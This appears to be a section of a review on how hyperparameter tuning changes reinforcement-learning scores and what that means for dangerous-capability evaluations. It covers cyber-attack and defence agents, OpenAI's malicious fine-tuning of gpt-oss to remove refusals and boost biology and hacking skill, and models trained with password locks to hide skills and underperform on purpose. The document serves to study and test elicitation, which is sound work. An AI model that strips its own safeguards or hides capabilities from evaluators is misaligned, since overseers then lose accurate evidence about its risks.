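The same study compared automated tuning with settings that other researchers had chosen by hand. It used PPO on three simulated robots and an algorithm called IDAAC on three video games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The researchers gave each automated method a budget of 16 full training runs, then 64. They repeated each search three times and tested the best settings on new random seeds.

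The table gives average scores for DEHB, the method that did best overall. DEHB tries many settings in short training runs and continues only with the promising ones. The numbers after ± show the spread, and the last column compares the averages for 64 runs with those for the hand-chosen settings.

| Task | Chosen by hand | DEHB, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs | Difference at 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
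| Ant (robot) | 3,448 ± 343 | 4,288 ± 1,017 | 4,696 ± 1,252 | +36% |
| Halfcheetah (robot) | 6,904 ± 377 | 4,928 ± 500 | 8,039 ± 636 | +16% |
| Humanoid (robot) | 3,235 ± 758 | 3,167 ± 874 | 5,205 ± 2,781 | +61% |
| Bigfish (game) | 6.8 ± 3.2 | 11.9 ± 4.3 | 9.4 ± 2.5 | +38% |
| Climber (game) | 4.1 ± 1.4 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | −5% |
| Plunder (game) | 11.8 ± 5.5 | 8.6 ± 2.6 | 8.7 ± 0.7 | −26% |

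The robot results come closer to measuring the gap between default and tuned agents. For all three robots, the researchers used a single set of hand-chosen settings from the simulator's published code. For the games, the developers of IDAAC had already spent 810 training runs on tuning and had chosen some values separately for each game, so it isn't surprising that 64 more runs improved results more consistently on the robots than on the games.

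Whether tuning beat the hand-chosen settings could depend on the budget. On Halfcheetah, DEHB's settings scored 29% below the hand-chosen ones after 16 runs but 16% above them after 64. An evaluator who stopped at 16 runs might have concluded that tuning could not improve performance on that task.

These gains are also uncertain. On Humanoid, where the percentage gain is largest, the spread in scores is more than half the average. DEHB was also the most successful of several methods, and random search with 64 runs did worse than the hand-chosen settings on all six tasks. On Ant, the settings random search found appeared to score 6,344, but they scored only 669 on fresh seeds. An evaluator can guard against a search that picks worse settings by testing the default on the same fresh seeds and keeping whichever does better.

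### Library defaults against tuned settings

The most direct measurement of the gap is for offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed record of how a person or another program behaved and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. *JumpStart* trained more than 160,000 policies this way, using 114 sets of recordings and ten algorithms. Some of the algorithms use reinforcement learning, while others only imitate the recorded behaviour. For most combinations of algorithm and recording set, *JumpStart* tried about 200 settings.

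They then measured how much of the benefit of tuning could come from better defaults. For each algorithm, they pooled the top 10% of settings from each task in a group. The new default was the median of the pooled values for each numerical hyperparameter and the most common option for each categorical one. They tested the new defaults on tasks not used to choose them, repeating the procedure until they had covered 25 tasks and six algorithms.

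The library's own defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and the tuned settings 0.93. The new defaults therefore recovered half of the 0.46-point gap between the library's defaults and the tuned settings, without any tuning on the new tasks. Each score is an average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme results can't distort it.

In the decomposition, the default's shortfall accounts for at least about 0.23 of the gap, because one fixed setting for each algorithm closed that much. A different fixed setting might have closed more. The rest of the gap is roughly the part that needs tuning for each task. This split is approximate, partly because the decomposition assumes ordinary averages.

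The gap of 0.46 may also be an underestimate, because the "tuned" score is the average for the top quarter of settings on each task, not the score of the best one. The researchers chose the top quarter because it gives a steadier estimate. When they retrained selected strong settings with new seeds, the overall scores were nearly identical, which suggests that luck accounts for little of the 0.93.

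### Which settings matter, and whether good values transfer

*JumpStart* also measured how much of an algorithm's sensitivity comes from a few hyperparameters. For one algorithm with 11 hyperparameters, the three most influential typically accounted for 71% of the total sensitivity on a given task, compared with 27% if all had mattered equally. In the tasks with continuous actions, the most influential hyperparameter was the discount factor for one algorithm, network size for another, and for a third, the strength of a penalty that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions.

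A hyperparameter that rarely mattered could still be the most important one on a particular task. It is therefore risky to use a harmless practice task to choose which hyperparameters to tune, and then tune only those on the dangerous task.

These rankings may understate the importance of some settings. The researchers measured influence with a rank correlation, which is strong when raising a setting steadily improves or steadily worsens the score. If a setting works best in the middle of its range and badly at both extremes, the correlation can be close to zero even though the setting matters a great deal. Learning rates often behave this way.

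Good values transferred between tasks better than the ranking of settings did. For each new task, the researchers found the range that contained most of the good values of each hyperparameter. The new defaults fell within that range 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. The library's defaults did so 33% to 63% of the time, and values drawn at random from the search did so 52% to 63% of the time. So for at least one algorithm, the library's defaults were in the good range less often than random values. The researchers tested each hyperparameter separately, so the results don't show whether the values work well together.

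Running more seeds does not replace trying other settings. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and recording, scores varied more between settings than between seeds, and the figure was still 83% after the researchers removed extreme settings. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings.

The gap also grew with the number of settings tried. In the continuous tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, while on Atari games the best score kept rising throughout the search.

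All of these numbers come from offline learning, where the agent trains on fixed recordings, so a bad setting can't spoil its training data. Many of the recordings came from skilled agents, so the offline agent didn't have to discover a rare reward by itself. For both reasons, the gap could be larger for agents that learn by acting, but the study didn't test this.

### Very large and very small differences

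Some reported differences are much larger than a doubling. In *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*, Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to control a predator chasing prey through a simulated space. They used the Stable-Baselines3 defaults for most settings and varied the learning rate by a factor of 1,000. In the condition most sensitive to learning rate, the reward differed by up to 3200% between the best and worst rates.

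That percentage exaggerates the difference. The agent earned 1 for catching the prey and −1 for running out of time, so two average rewards can't differ by more than 2 points. A 3200% change therefore requires a starting figure close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.03 to 0.99 is 3200%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.99 is 98%. The learning rate clearly made a large difference, but the percentage isn't comparable to the 36% gain on Ant. It is also, again, the difference between the best value and the worst.

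Crowder and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that learns from failed attempts by treating the predator's final position as the goal. Its reward changed by at most 76% across the same learning rates. It may depend less on a well-chosen learning rate because it gets useful feedback from nearly every attempt. If so, the gap between default and tuned agents could be especially large on tasks with rare rewards, which would include many long attacks.

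*Delightful Policy Gradient* reports a case at the other extreme, a cart-and-pole experiment in which no value of one PPO setting clearly beat the default. It also reports that its own algorithm matched or beat the alternatives on 28 control tasks without per-task tuning. A fixed setting can evidently compete across a wide range of tasks, but without a tuned version for comparison, the result doesn't show how much tuning would have added.

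CQL, an offline algorithm, also showed a small gap. It came last of the ten algorithms on *JumpStart*'s continuous tasks, and the researchers suspected a fault in their own version. They ran the original code, mostly with the published settings or the original researchers' tuning advice, and it performed about as well as their extensively tuned version. Poor tuning therefore probably doesn't explain CQL's low score on those tasks. On Atari games, it came third out of five.

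A small gap between default and tuned agents can arise for different reasons. The default may suit the task, the search may have left out the setting that matters, or the algorithm may do badly at every setting tried. The evaluator has measured something close to the agent's best performance only in the first case, and the size of the gap doesn't show which case applies.

### Why no single figure exists

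Even for two fixed agents, the size of the gap depends on the scale. For example, if the default earns a return of 3,000 and the best setting earns 5,000, the improvement is 67%. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns across the search are 1,000 and 5,000, the gap in normalised score is 0.50. If the researcher then adds many terrible settings to the search and the 5th percentile falls to −3,000, the normalised gap shrinks to 2,000 / 8,000 = 0.25.

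The starting point also varies. Stable-Baselines3 and the library it replaced have different defaults for PPO, and Eimer and colleagues used different starting values for each family of tasks, such as a learning rate of 0.001 for the pendulum and the two-part arm but 0.0001 for the robots. The gap will usually be smaller when tuning starts from values already adjusted to similar tasks than when it starts from a library's general defaults.

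Papers also differ in how they define the tuned score. *JumpStart* averaged the top quarter of settings, Eimer and colleagues tested each search's winner on fresh seeds, and Adkins and colleagues took the best of 625 settings by average return during training. Each choice gives a different tuned score from the same training runs. A larger search budget or a wider range of hyperparameter values can raise the score further.

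For these reasons, an evaluator can't correct a low score by adding a published gap to it. In the invented network example, the default agent broke into 30% of practice networks. *JumpStart*'s gap of 0.46 doesn't mean tuning would raise this to 76%, because 0.46 is a fraction of the distance between random and recorded behaviour on other tasks. The evaluator would have to compare default and tuned agents on the practice networks, or at least on tasks much closer to them than video games and running robots.

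## How large is the gap in agents trained for cyber attack and defence?

Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) made the clearest comparison of default and tuned agents in cybersecurity. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, they trained pairs of agents to defend a simulated ship's control network. After a million training steps, the agents with tuned settings won almost every time, while those with default settings mostly drew. The default agents apparently caught up later, so the size of the gap depended on when training stopped. Other cyber studies show that settings matter, but they either leave out the default settings or don't report the scores needed to calculate the gap.

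### Why simulated networks are the closest match

For agents trained from scratch, simulated networks are the closest published setting to a dangerous-capability evaluation. They let an agent practise offensive cyber skills without affecting real machines. These tasks also differ from running robots in ways that matter for the default settings. The agent picks its actions from a list, sees only part of the network, and may have to wait many steps for an action to lead to a reward.

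None of these four experiments was designed to measure danger, though. Three of them, including the maritime study, trained defenders, and the fourth trained attackers to find out which version of PPO performs best when some information is hidden. None defined a score above which an agent would count as dangerous.

Results for defenders are only a rough guide to results for attackers. Defenders typically lose points throughout a successful attack, so they get frequent feedback. The gap between their default and tuned performance may therefore be smaller than for an attacker that gets a single reward at the end.

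### What 66 papers left out

*SoK*, the cybersecurity review, covers 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that mainly applied reinforcement learning with neural networks to a security problem. The initial search found 1,603 papers. The researchers kept 363 that had appeared at a leading conference or averaged more than ten citations a year, then selected the 66 from these.

Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 common faults. They agreed on 81.5% of their ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous. Three of the faults concern training:

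| What the paper should report | Complete | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 21 (31.8%) | 24 (36.4%) | 21 (31.8%) |
| Several training runs, with their variation | 22 (33.3%) | 6 (9.1%) | 38 (57.6%) |
| Convergence (evidence that learning had levelled off) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) | 28 (42.4%) |

Of the 66 papers, 47 (71.2%) showed convergence only partly or not at all, making this the most common of the 11 problems. Another problem, incomplete reporting of hyperparameters, affected 45 papers, so at least 26 had both. Readers of those papers may be unable to tell which settings the agent had or whether it was still improving when training stopped.

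Some of these researchers may have tuned their agents carefully without reporting it, and the review didn't count how many used default settings. The missing details therefore don't prove that the training was poor, but an evaluator still shouldn't cite a low score from such a paper as evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can't do the task.

### One changed setting in MiniCAGE

To show how much a single setting can matter, the same researchers trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 machines. A scripted attacker tries to reach a critical server, and the agent tries to stop it. The score is a sum of penalties, so the best possible score is zero. For example, the agent loses 0.1 points for each compromised user machine and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the server.

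The researchers trained one group of PPO agents with the Stable-Baselines3 defaults and three more groups, each with one setting changed: the learning rate, the discount factor or the clip range. Each group had 20 agents, which trained for 2.5 million steps.

*SoK* describes the differences in final performance as drastic but gives no figure for the gap. It shows learning curves without printing the final scores or the three changed values. In these curves, the default agents and those with a different clip range had levelled off by 2.0 to 2.5 million steps, with little variation. The agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving at 2.5 million steps, and their results varied more.

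The default agents' flat curve shows only that agents with those settings had stopped improving. An evaluator who had run only those agents would have seen a flat curve and consistent results, and might naturally have concluded that this was about the best a PPO defender could do. Two of the three alternatives were still improving at 2.5 million steps, so even the ranking at that point might have changed with more training.

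Running only one agent per setting could also have misled the evaluator. At 500,000 steps, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the changed learning rate appeared to be the second-best result of the four. The average for that setting was lower, so a single lucky agent would have made it look better than it was.

This experiment tried only one other value for each of three hyperparameters, and some of those values may have been worse than the default, so it wasn't a search for better settings. The "default" group may also not have used all of the library's defaults, because the paper lists six passes over each rollout for MiniCAGE, while the library's default is ten.

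Training conditions could change the score greatly even when the settings were fixed. In a separate MiniCAGE test, defenders trained to move first in each step averaged −17.2 when they also moved first in testing, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 on that same test. An evaluator could easily have blamed the −72.7 on the algorithm or its settings, when the cause was the move order the agents had trained with.

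### How the gap changes with training length

In the maritime simulator, an attacker spreads through the ship's control network towards critical equipment such as the propulsion system. The two defenders win if they clear the network within 50 steps, lose if the attacker infects critical equipment, and otherwise draw. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

Wilson and colleagues used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and ran what they call a brief grid search over eleven hyperparameters. A grid search tries combinations of values from a fixed list. The learning rate, discount factor, clip range and advantage-estimation parameter (λ) made the most difference.

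According to the paper's abstract, the default agents won only sporadically over one million steps, and most episodes ended in a draw. But according to the main text, they learned more slowly than the tuned agents and still reached an optimal policy. The most likely explanation is that they reached it after the millionth step, although the paper doesn't report when.

If so, the gap first grew and then closed. With n for the number of training steps,

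gap(n) = tuned score after n steps − default score after n steps

Early in training, the gap would have been small because neither pair had learned much. In a later comparison of algorithms, which probably used the tuned settings, MAPPO agents still drew most episodes at 200,000 steps and reached an average outcome of 1 after about 800,000. At one million steps, a default pair that mostly drew would have averaged around 0.5, a gap of about half the scale. Once the default pair also reached an optimal policy, the gap would have been close to zero.

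An evaluator who stopped the default run at one million steps would have concluded that these agents could hold off an attacker but rarely clear the network. Either tuning or further training would have corrected this conclusion. Further training may have been quicker, since a million steps took only about an hour.

The tuned agents also required more training steps than their learning curve shows, because the curve leaves out the hyperparameter search. Wilson and colleagues don't state how many combinations they tried. A full grid with just two values for each of eleven hyperparameters would need 2,048 runs, so a brief search presumably covered far fewer. A fair comparison would train the default agents for as many steps as the search and the final tuned run used together.

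Training a default agent for longer won't always close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that PPO-based agents kept improving under most of the settings they tried, but the researchers had deliberately added rewards and penalties within each episode. Without those signals, the gap might remain however long the default agents trained.

A score near 0.5 can also come from missing information. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often attack alerts reached the defenders. The agents averaged 0.496 with no alerts, drawing nearly every episode, and 0.9995 when every alert got through.

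### A search over 648 settings without a default run

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained defenders in CybORG, using a modified version of the network task that MiniCAGE reproduces. They tried 162 settings for PPO and 486 for DQN, which had more hyperparameters to vary. Each setting had five runs of 150 episodes, and its score was the average reward over the last ten episodes of those runs. The paper prints the three best results for each algorithm:

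| Rank | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −48.5 | −107.7 |
| 2 | −50.3 | −136.0 |
| 3 | −53.4 | −141.3 |

The two best DQN configurations score 28 points apart, though they differ in only one setting, the number of past experiences the agent stores (300 or 200). With only five runs each, luck could account for some of that difference. The results don't show how bad the other configurations were, and the search had no default run to compare them with.

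The best PPO setting had less than half the penalty of DQN. An evaluator who had tested only DQN could have cited 486 settings as evidence that the task was very hard.

The runs were also very short. The paper lists an episode size of 32, which would make 150 episodes only 4,800 steps, compared with 2.5 million in the MiniCAGE experiment. With Stable-Baselines3's default rollout length of 2,048 steps, an agent would have completed only two rollouts. The library's defaults would probably have scored very poorly in this search, even if they could have done well with longer training.

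Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have ended before the agents had finished learning. The best PPO agents levelled off at around episode 100, but at different scores in different runs. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were getting stuck in mediocre policies. They searched for settings again with Optuna, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, and added an entropy bonus.

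The second search selected a learning rate of 0.0016, compared with a maximum of 0.001 in the first. Its batches and rollouts each contained 256 steps, compared with earlier maximums of 16 and 64. These values were all outside the first search's range, so more runs per combination would not have found them. The paper doesn't report a matching score for these settings, so the improvement is unknown.

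### Attackers tuned over 250 trials

In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) trained agents for penetration testing, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses before a criminal finds them. They criticise earlier studies of automated penetration testing for a lack of rigorous tuning, which makes it unclear whether a reported gain came from a better algorithm or better settings.

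In their simulator, each episode generates a new network of five to eight machines, and the agent has to gain full control of two sensitive ones. After each action, it sees only that action's result. Plain PPO has no memory of earlier results, so the researchers compared it with four versions that have some access to them. One receives a running record of everything the agent has discovered.

Each of the five versions went through the same tuning procedure:

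1. Optuna proposed settings, and an agent trained with them for up to five million steps.
2. After every million steps, the researchers tested the agent on 100 episodes with newly generated networks.
3. From the second test onwards, Optuna could stop a trial that was doing worse than the median of earlier trials at the same stage.
4. After 250 trials, the researchers retrained the best settings with five new seeds.

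The early stopping could have removed slow learners. Trials could end after two million steps, but three of the five versions, including plain PPO, took about four million to level off, even with their best settings.

This study didn't include a default run either, but its best settings show how far the search moved from the Stable-Baselines3 defaults. The last column is for a version of the agent that receives its most recent observations together.

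| Setting | Default | Best for plain PPO | Best with recent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Advantage-estimation parameter (λ) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Rollout length | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

For plain PPO, the entropy coefficient accounted for about half of the variation in results between trials. The best value was the highest in the search, so a higher one might have worked better. The default of 0 was below the lowest value in the search, so a default agent might have done badly, although nobody tested one. The version with recent observations kept three of the five defaults, but its best discount factor and plain PPO's were on opposite sides of the default. Settings tuned for one version may therefore suit another poorly, even on the same task.

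These results fit the documentation for the Stable-Baselines3 library, which says that recent algorithms such as PPO normally need little tuning, but warns users not to expect the default settings to work in every environment.

Tuning didn't make up for plain PPO's lack of memory. After 250 tuning trials, plain PPO reliably completed the attack but took far more steps than the other versions. The agent with the running record learned about four times as fast and earned the highest reward. An evaluator who had spent the whole budget on plain PPO would have reported an inefficient attacker, and more trials with the same observations might not have changed that.

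The networks used for training mattered too. Agents with the running record averaged a reward of 195 when they were trained and tested on the same four fixed networks, but did very badly on 100 new ones. Agents trained on constantly changing networks averaged 167 on both familiar and new ones. If an evaluator trains an agent on a few fixed networks and tests it on others, a low score may only mean that the agent memorised its training examples.

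*SoK* found a similar effect from better observations in an agent that looks for a common type of website flaw. In the original design, several different situations looked identical to the agent, and it found 75.2% of the flaws on average over 20 runs. After the researchers made those situations distinguishable, it found 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59.4% to 90.9% and 76.7% to 94.0%), so the size of the gain is uncertain. A search over learning rates and clip ranges would not have let the agent tell those situations apart.

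## How much does tuning matter when a language model is trained further by reinforcement learning?

In one 2026 experiment, tripling the learning rate cut a 7-billion-parameter language model's gain from PPO by more than half. But the researchers were training the model to give safe answers, so the result doesn't show how much settings matter for bringing out a dangerous skill. OpenAI has trained a model for dangerous skills and tested it, but didn't publish a comparison of settings. Further training also tends to change other things, such as the model's tools and its willingness to answer, which can change the score a lot on their own.

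### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before OpenAI released its weights. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect relevant training data, and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, but could train an existing one much further.

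The researchers used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Their training had three parts:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks.
- **Biology.** They trained the model on biology questions while it could browse the web. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
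- **Hacking.** They trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

Scores rose most clearly on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model may already have known many of the answers, so the difference isn't all new skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. On a test of finding errors in protocols, the trained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers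 had built training data specifically for that skill.

Hacking scores hardly changed. The model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence intervals of the old one. On five simulated networks, every model in the comparison scored 0% unless it received hints.

The two changes that helped in biology could not help much here, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Most of the trained model's failures came from weak general skills, such as running slow commands until time ran out or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

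A poorly tuned training run could also have left the hacking score flat. The researchers tried three other methods, including training the model to imitate successful solutions and letting it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. This is some evidence that the model didn't have a large hidden skill that better reinforcement-learning settings alone would have revealed, although imitation training also has settings that could have been poorly tuned.

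The hacking results are also for models from 2025, when OpenAI judged its most capable released models to be well below High for cybersecurity, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Hacking-specific training gave gpt-oss only a small benefit, and this result may not hold for newer models that manage their time and tools better.

### How much tuning OpenAI reported

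Wallace and colleagues mention "mild hyperparameter tuning" for the step that removed refusals, but they don't say how many settings they tried. They give no tuning budget for biology or hacking. Their starting settings probably suited the model better than a public library's defaults would have, because OpenAI had already used the same software to train similar models. But without scores for other settings, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gap between default and tuned performance.

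Tuning could matter even for the step that removed refusals, although its goal sounds simple. Training that is too aggressive might stop the refusals but damage the model's knowledge or reasoning. An evaluator would then see a low score from a model that no longer refuses, and could easily conclude that it lacked the skill.

Wallace and colleagues list three reasons why they may not have reached the model's best performance, and poorly chosen hyperparameters aren't among them. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, including exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and earlier studies had improved performance with software that helps an agent track its progress and delegate tasks. More training on text, such as the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning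 couldn't.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan for the study and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI's model card lists which of these the company adopted and which it didn't. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could implement within 14 business days, and a long hyperparameter search on a model of this size would have been hard to fit into that time.

The assumed attacker might not face the same deadline. If one training run cost, say, $100,000, an attacker with $2 million could try about 20 settings. A worst-case test that uses a single setting for its main run therefore leaves out tuning that an attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford.

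### An uneven comparison with other models

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't give these models the same tools or malicious training, and they acknowledge that this understates the models' worst case. As a partial substitute, they tested a commercial research assistant that appeared to be a version of DeepSeek with web browsing. On a set of external biology tests, the trained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing. A gap that small might disappear if DeepSeek received the same training.

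One of OpenAI's conclusions was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get from open models. The unequal treatment strengthens this conclusion, because if the rival models could do better than they scored, gpt-oss added even less. But the same scores are poor evidence that a rival is safe, and a ranking based on them would partly reflect which models received the extra training.

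OpenAI's other main comparison, with o3, depends on how well it trained gpt-oss. OpenAI's summary of the tests says the released version was below its indicative thresholds for High. After the malicious training, gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the rest, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If better settings would have raised gpt-oss well above o3, the comparison would no longer support the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High too. Under-tuning gpt-oss therefore makes the release look safer than it was, which is the opposite of the effect of under-tuning a rival model.

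### A sweep of PPO and GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on settings, from safety training. The researchers used PPO and GRPO to train Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A separate reward model scored how safe each answer was. They list 13 runs for each algorithm and report the largest rise in average reward that each run achieved over the original model while staying within a fixed distance of it.

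The PPO runs gained between 0.918 and 2.084, while the GRPO runs gained between 1.886 and 2.117. In three pairs of PPO runs, the only listed difference is the learning rate. The penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from the original, and the temperature controls how random the answers are.

| Penalty | Temperature | Passes over the data | Gain at a learning rate of 0.000001 | Gain at 0.000003 |
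|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.908 | 0.918 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.698 | 1.411 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.544 | 1.810 |

The higher learning rate cut the gain by 52% in the first pair and 17% in the second, but raised it by 17% in the third. If these differences are real, the best learning rate depends on the other settings, so an evaluator who tuned it and then changed the penalty might have to retune the learning rate.

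However, each of these numbers comes from a single run. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909. That difference of 0.195, which could come from the seed or an unlisted setting, is most of the 0.231 gap between the best and worst GRPO runs. A difference of 0.195 could also explain the 17% changes for PPO, but the drop from 1.908 to 0.918 is about five times as large.

GRPO's narrower range doesn't prove that it needs less tuning, because the GRPO penalties differed by a factor of about 7, compared with 50 for PPO, and the researchers may have chosen a better range for GRPO from the start.

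When the exercise was repeated with a smaller model that summarised online posts, gains ranged from 0.011 to 0.214 with PPO and from 0.175 to 0.282 with GRPO. Lowering the PPO penalty from 0.007 to 0.005, with the other listed settings fixed, reduced the gain from 0.163 to 0.011.

None of the runs is labelled "default", so the sweep gives a range between settings, not the gap between default and tuned settings. The reward model scored the safety of answers, so a higher score meant that it rated the model as better at avoiding harm, not that the model had gained a dangerous capability. Scores can also rise without the answers improving, if the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The sweep shows that settings can greatly change how well a language model learns what its trainers reward, but not how many more break-ins a tuned model would complete or how many more biology questions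 it would answer correctly.

### Measuring the shortfall without finding the best settings

The same study offers a way to estimate how much improvement a training run has missed. Normally, an evaluator can compare a run only with other runs, so if all of them used poor settings, the best one may still look good. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead calculate the highest average reward that any training method could reach for a given distance from the original model. They need only a sample of the original model's answers and their rewards:

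largest gain = E[r × exp(r/λ)] / E[exp(r/λ)] − E[r]

Here r is the reward of an answer, λ is the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over the original model's answers to one question. The exponential gives more weight to answers with high rewards, especially when the penalty is weak.

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 1% of attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a penalty of 0.2, each success has a weight of exp(5), or about 148, and each failure has a weight of 1. The first term, which is the success rate of the best possible model at that penalty, is then (0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99), or about 60%. If a GRPO run moved the model as far from its starting point as this best model but reached only 20%, the evaluator would know that training had fallen 40 percentage points short of what was possible.

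In the safety experiment, the largest gain possible in principle was 2.764. The best GRPO run reached 77% of that, the best PPO run 75% and the worst PPO run 33%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the shortfall in even the best runs as a sign that the algorithms themselves need to improve, although a wider sweep might have closed some of the gap.

This method has a serious weakness for dangerous-capability evaluations, because it can detect only skills that appear in the sample. If no sampled attempt succeeds, the estimated gain is zero. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would fail in all 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. The researchers found that estimates from 10 or 100 samples were too low, while about 1,000 samples were enough for most of the range they studied. But their reward model gave every answer a graded score, and a test that rewards only a rare complete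 success could need many more samples.

### Online training can do better and fail more suddenly

Zhou and colleagues compared methods for training an 8-billion-parameter model to use software tools. They tested the model on calculation tasks with a clear right answer, such as planning a trip or decoding a message. Before training, it solved 20.3% of them on a single attempt. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed batch of the model's earlier attempts, raised this to 31.8%. Online methods, which keep collecting new attempts as the model improves, raised it to 43.2%.

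But the online methods were less stable and needed more careful tuning. Without careful tuning, GRPO's success rate suddenly fell to 0% at the end of training. An evaluator who tested only the final version would have reported that the model couldn't do any of the tasks, although the original model could do a fifth of them.

An evaluator can guard against this failure by saving versions of the model throughout training and testing the best one on fresh tasks. This would avoid reporting a score lower than the model had before training, but it wouldn't recover what the model might have learned with better settings.

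The results also make it hard to recommend one method for every evaluation. With little time for tuning, an offline method may give a more dependable score. But in this experiment, using only an offline method would have missed more than 11 percentage points. The experiment covers one model and one group of harmless tasks, so the gap could be very different for other models or tasks.

### Training a model to reveal a skill that researchers hid

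When further training fails, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the training was poor. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by further training without the password. Because they knew the model had the skill, they could attribute any failure to the elicitation.

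Good demonstrations worked best. On tasks that required long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The researchers also tested methods for an evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can tell which answers are correct. In one method, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it to imitate 64 of the best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. They chose 64 after a small search in which it did better than 16 or 256 for the same amount of computing.

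These simple forms of reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes in code. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved the problems. Without correct attempts, the training had nothing to reinforce, and GRPO loses its training signal in the same way. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped because it gave the model some successes to learn from.

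Greenblatt and colleagues also tried PPO, but "found it difficult to get it working". Because they knew the model had a hidden skill, they could recognise this as a problem with the training. An evaluator who had tried only PPO on an ordinary model would not have known whether the skill was there, and might have reported that the model lacked it.

A deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than a natural one. The researchers had trained the models to be good at these tasks before hiding the skill, so the strong behaviour was probably still easy to bring out. In a small experiment, models that had the password lock from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it later. The weak behaviour was also an imitation of the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on, and real models might produce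 fewer of these.

Later results are mixed. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues had PPO and GRPO beating simpler methods, at least with careful tuning. Wallace and colleagues, who mainly used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, found that imitation training did not improve the model's hacking, even with successful solutions from a stronger model. This is consistent with the 2024 results, because a few demonstrations can reveal a skill a model already has but may not be enough to teach it a new one.

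### Separating settings from everything else

In 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 had improved through OpenAI's post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The 195 test tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website, weren't designed to test dangerous capabilities. With the same basic tools, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

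The rise from 5% to 30% reflects everything OpenAI did after the initial training, so it doesn't show how much came from reinforcement learning or from its settings. The rise may also be overstated, because METR had spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the raw model. The later gain might have been larger if METR had been able to use reinforcement learning on the model and had full access to its weights.

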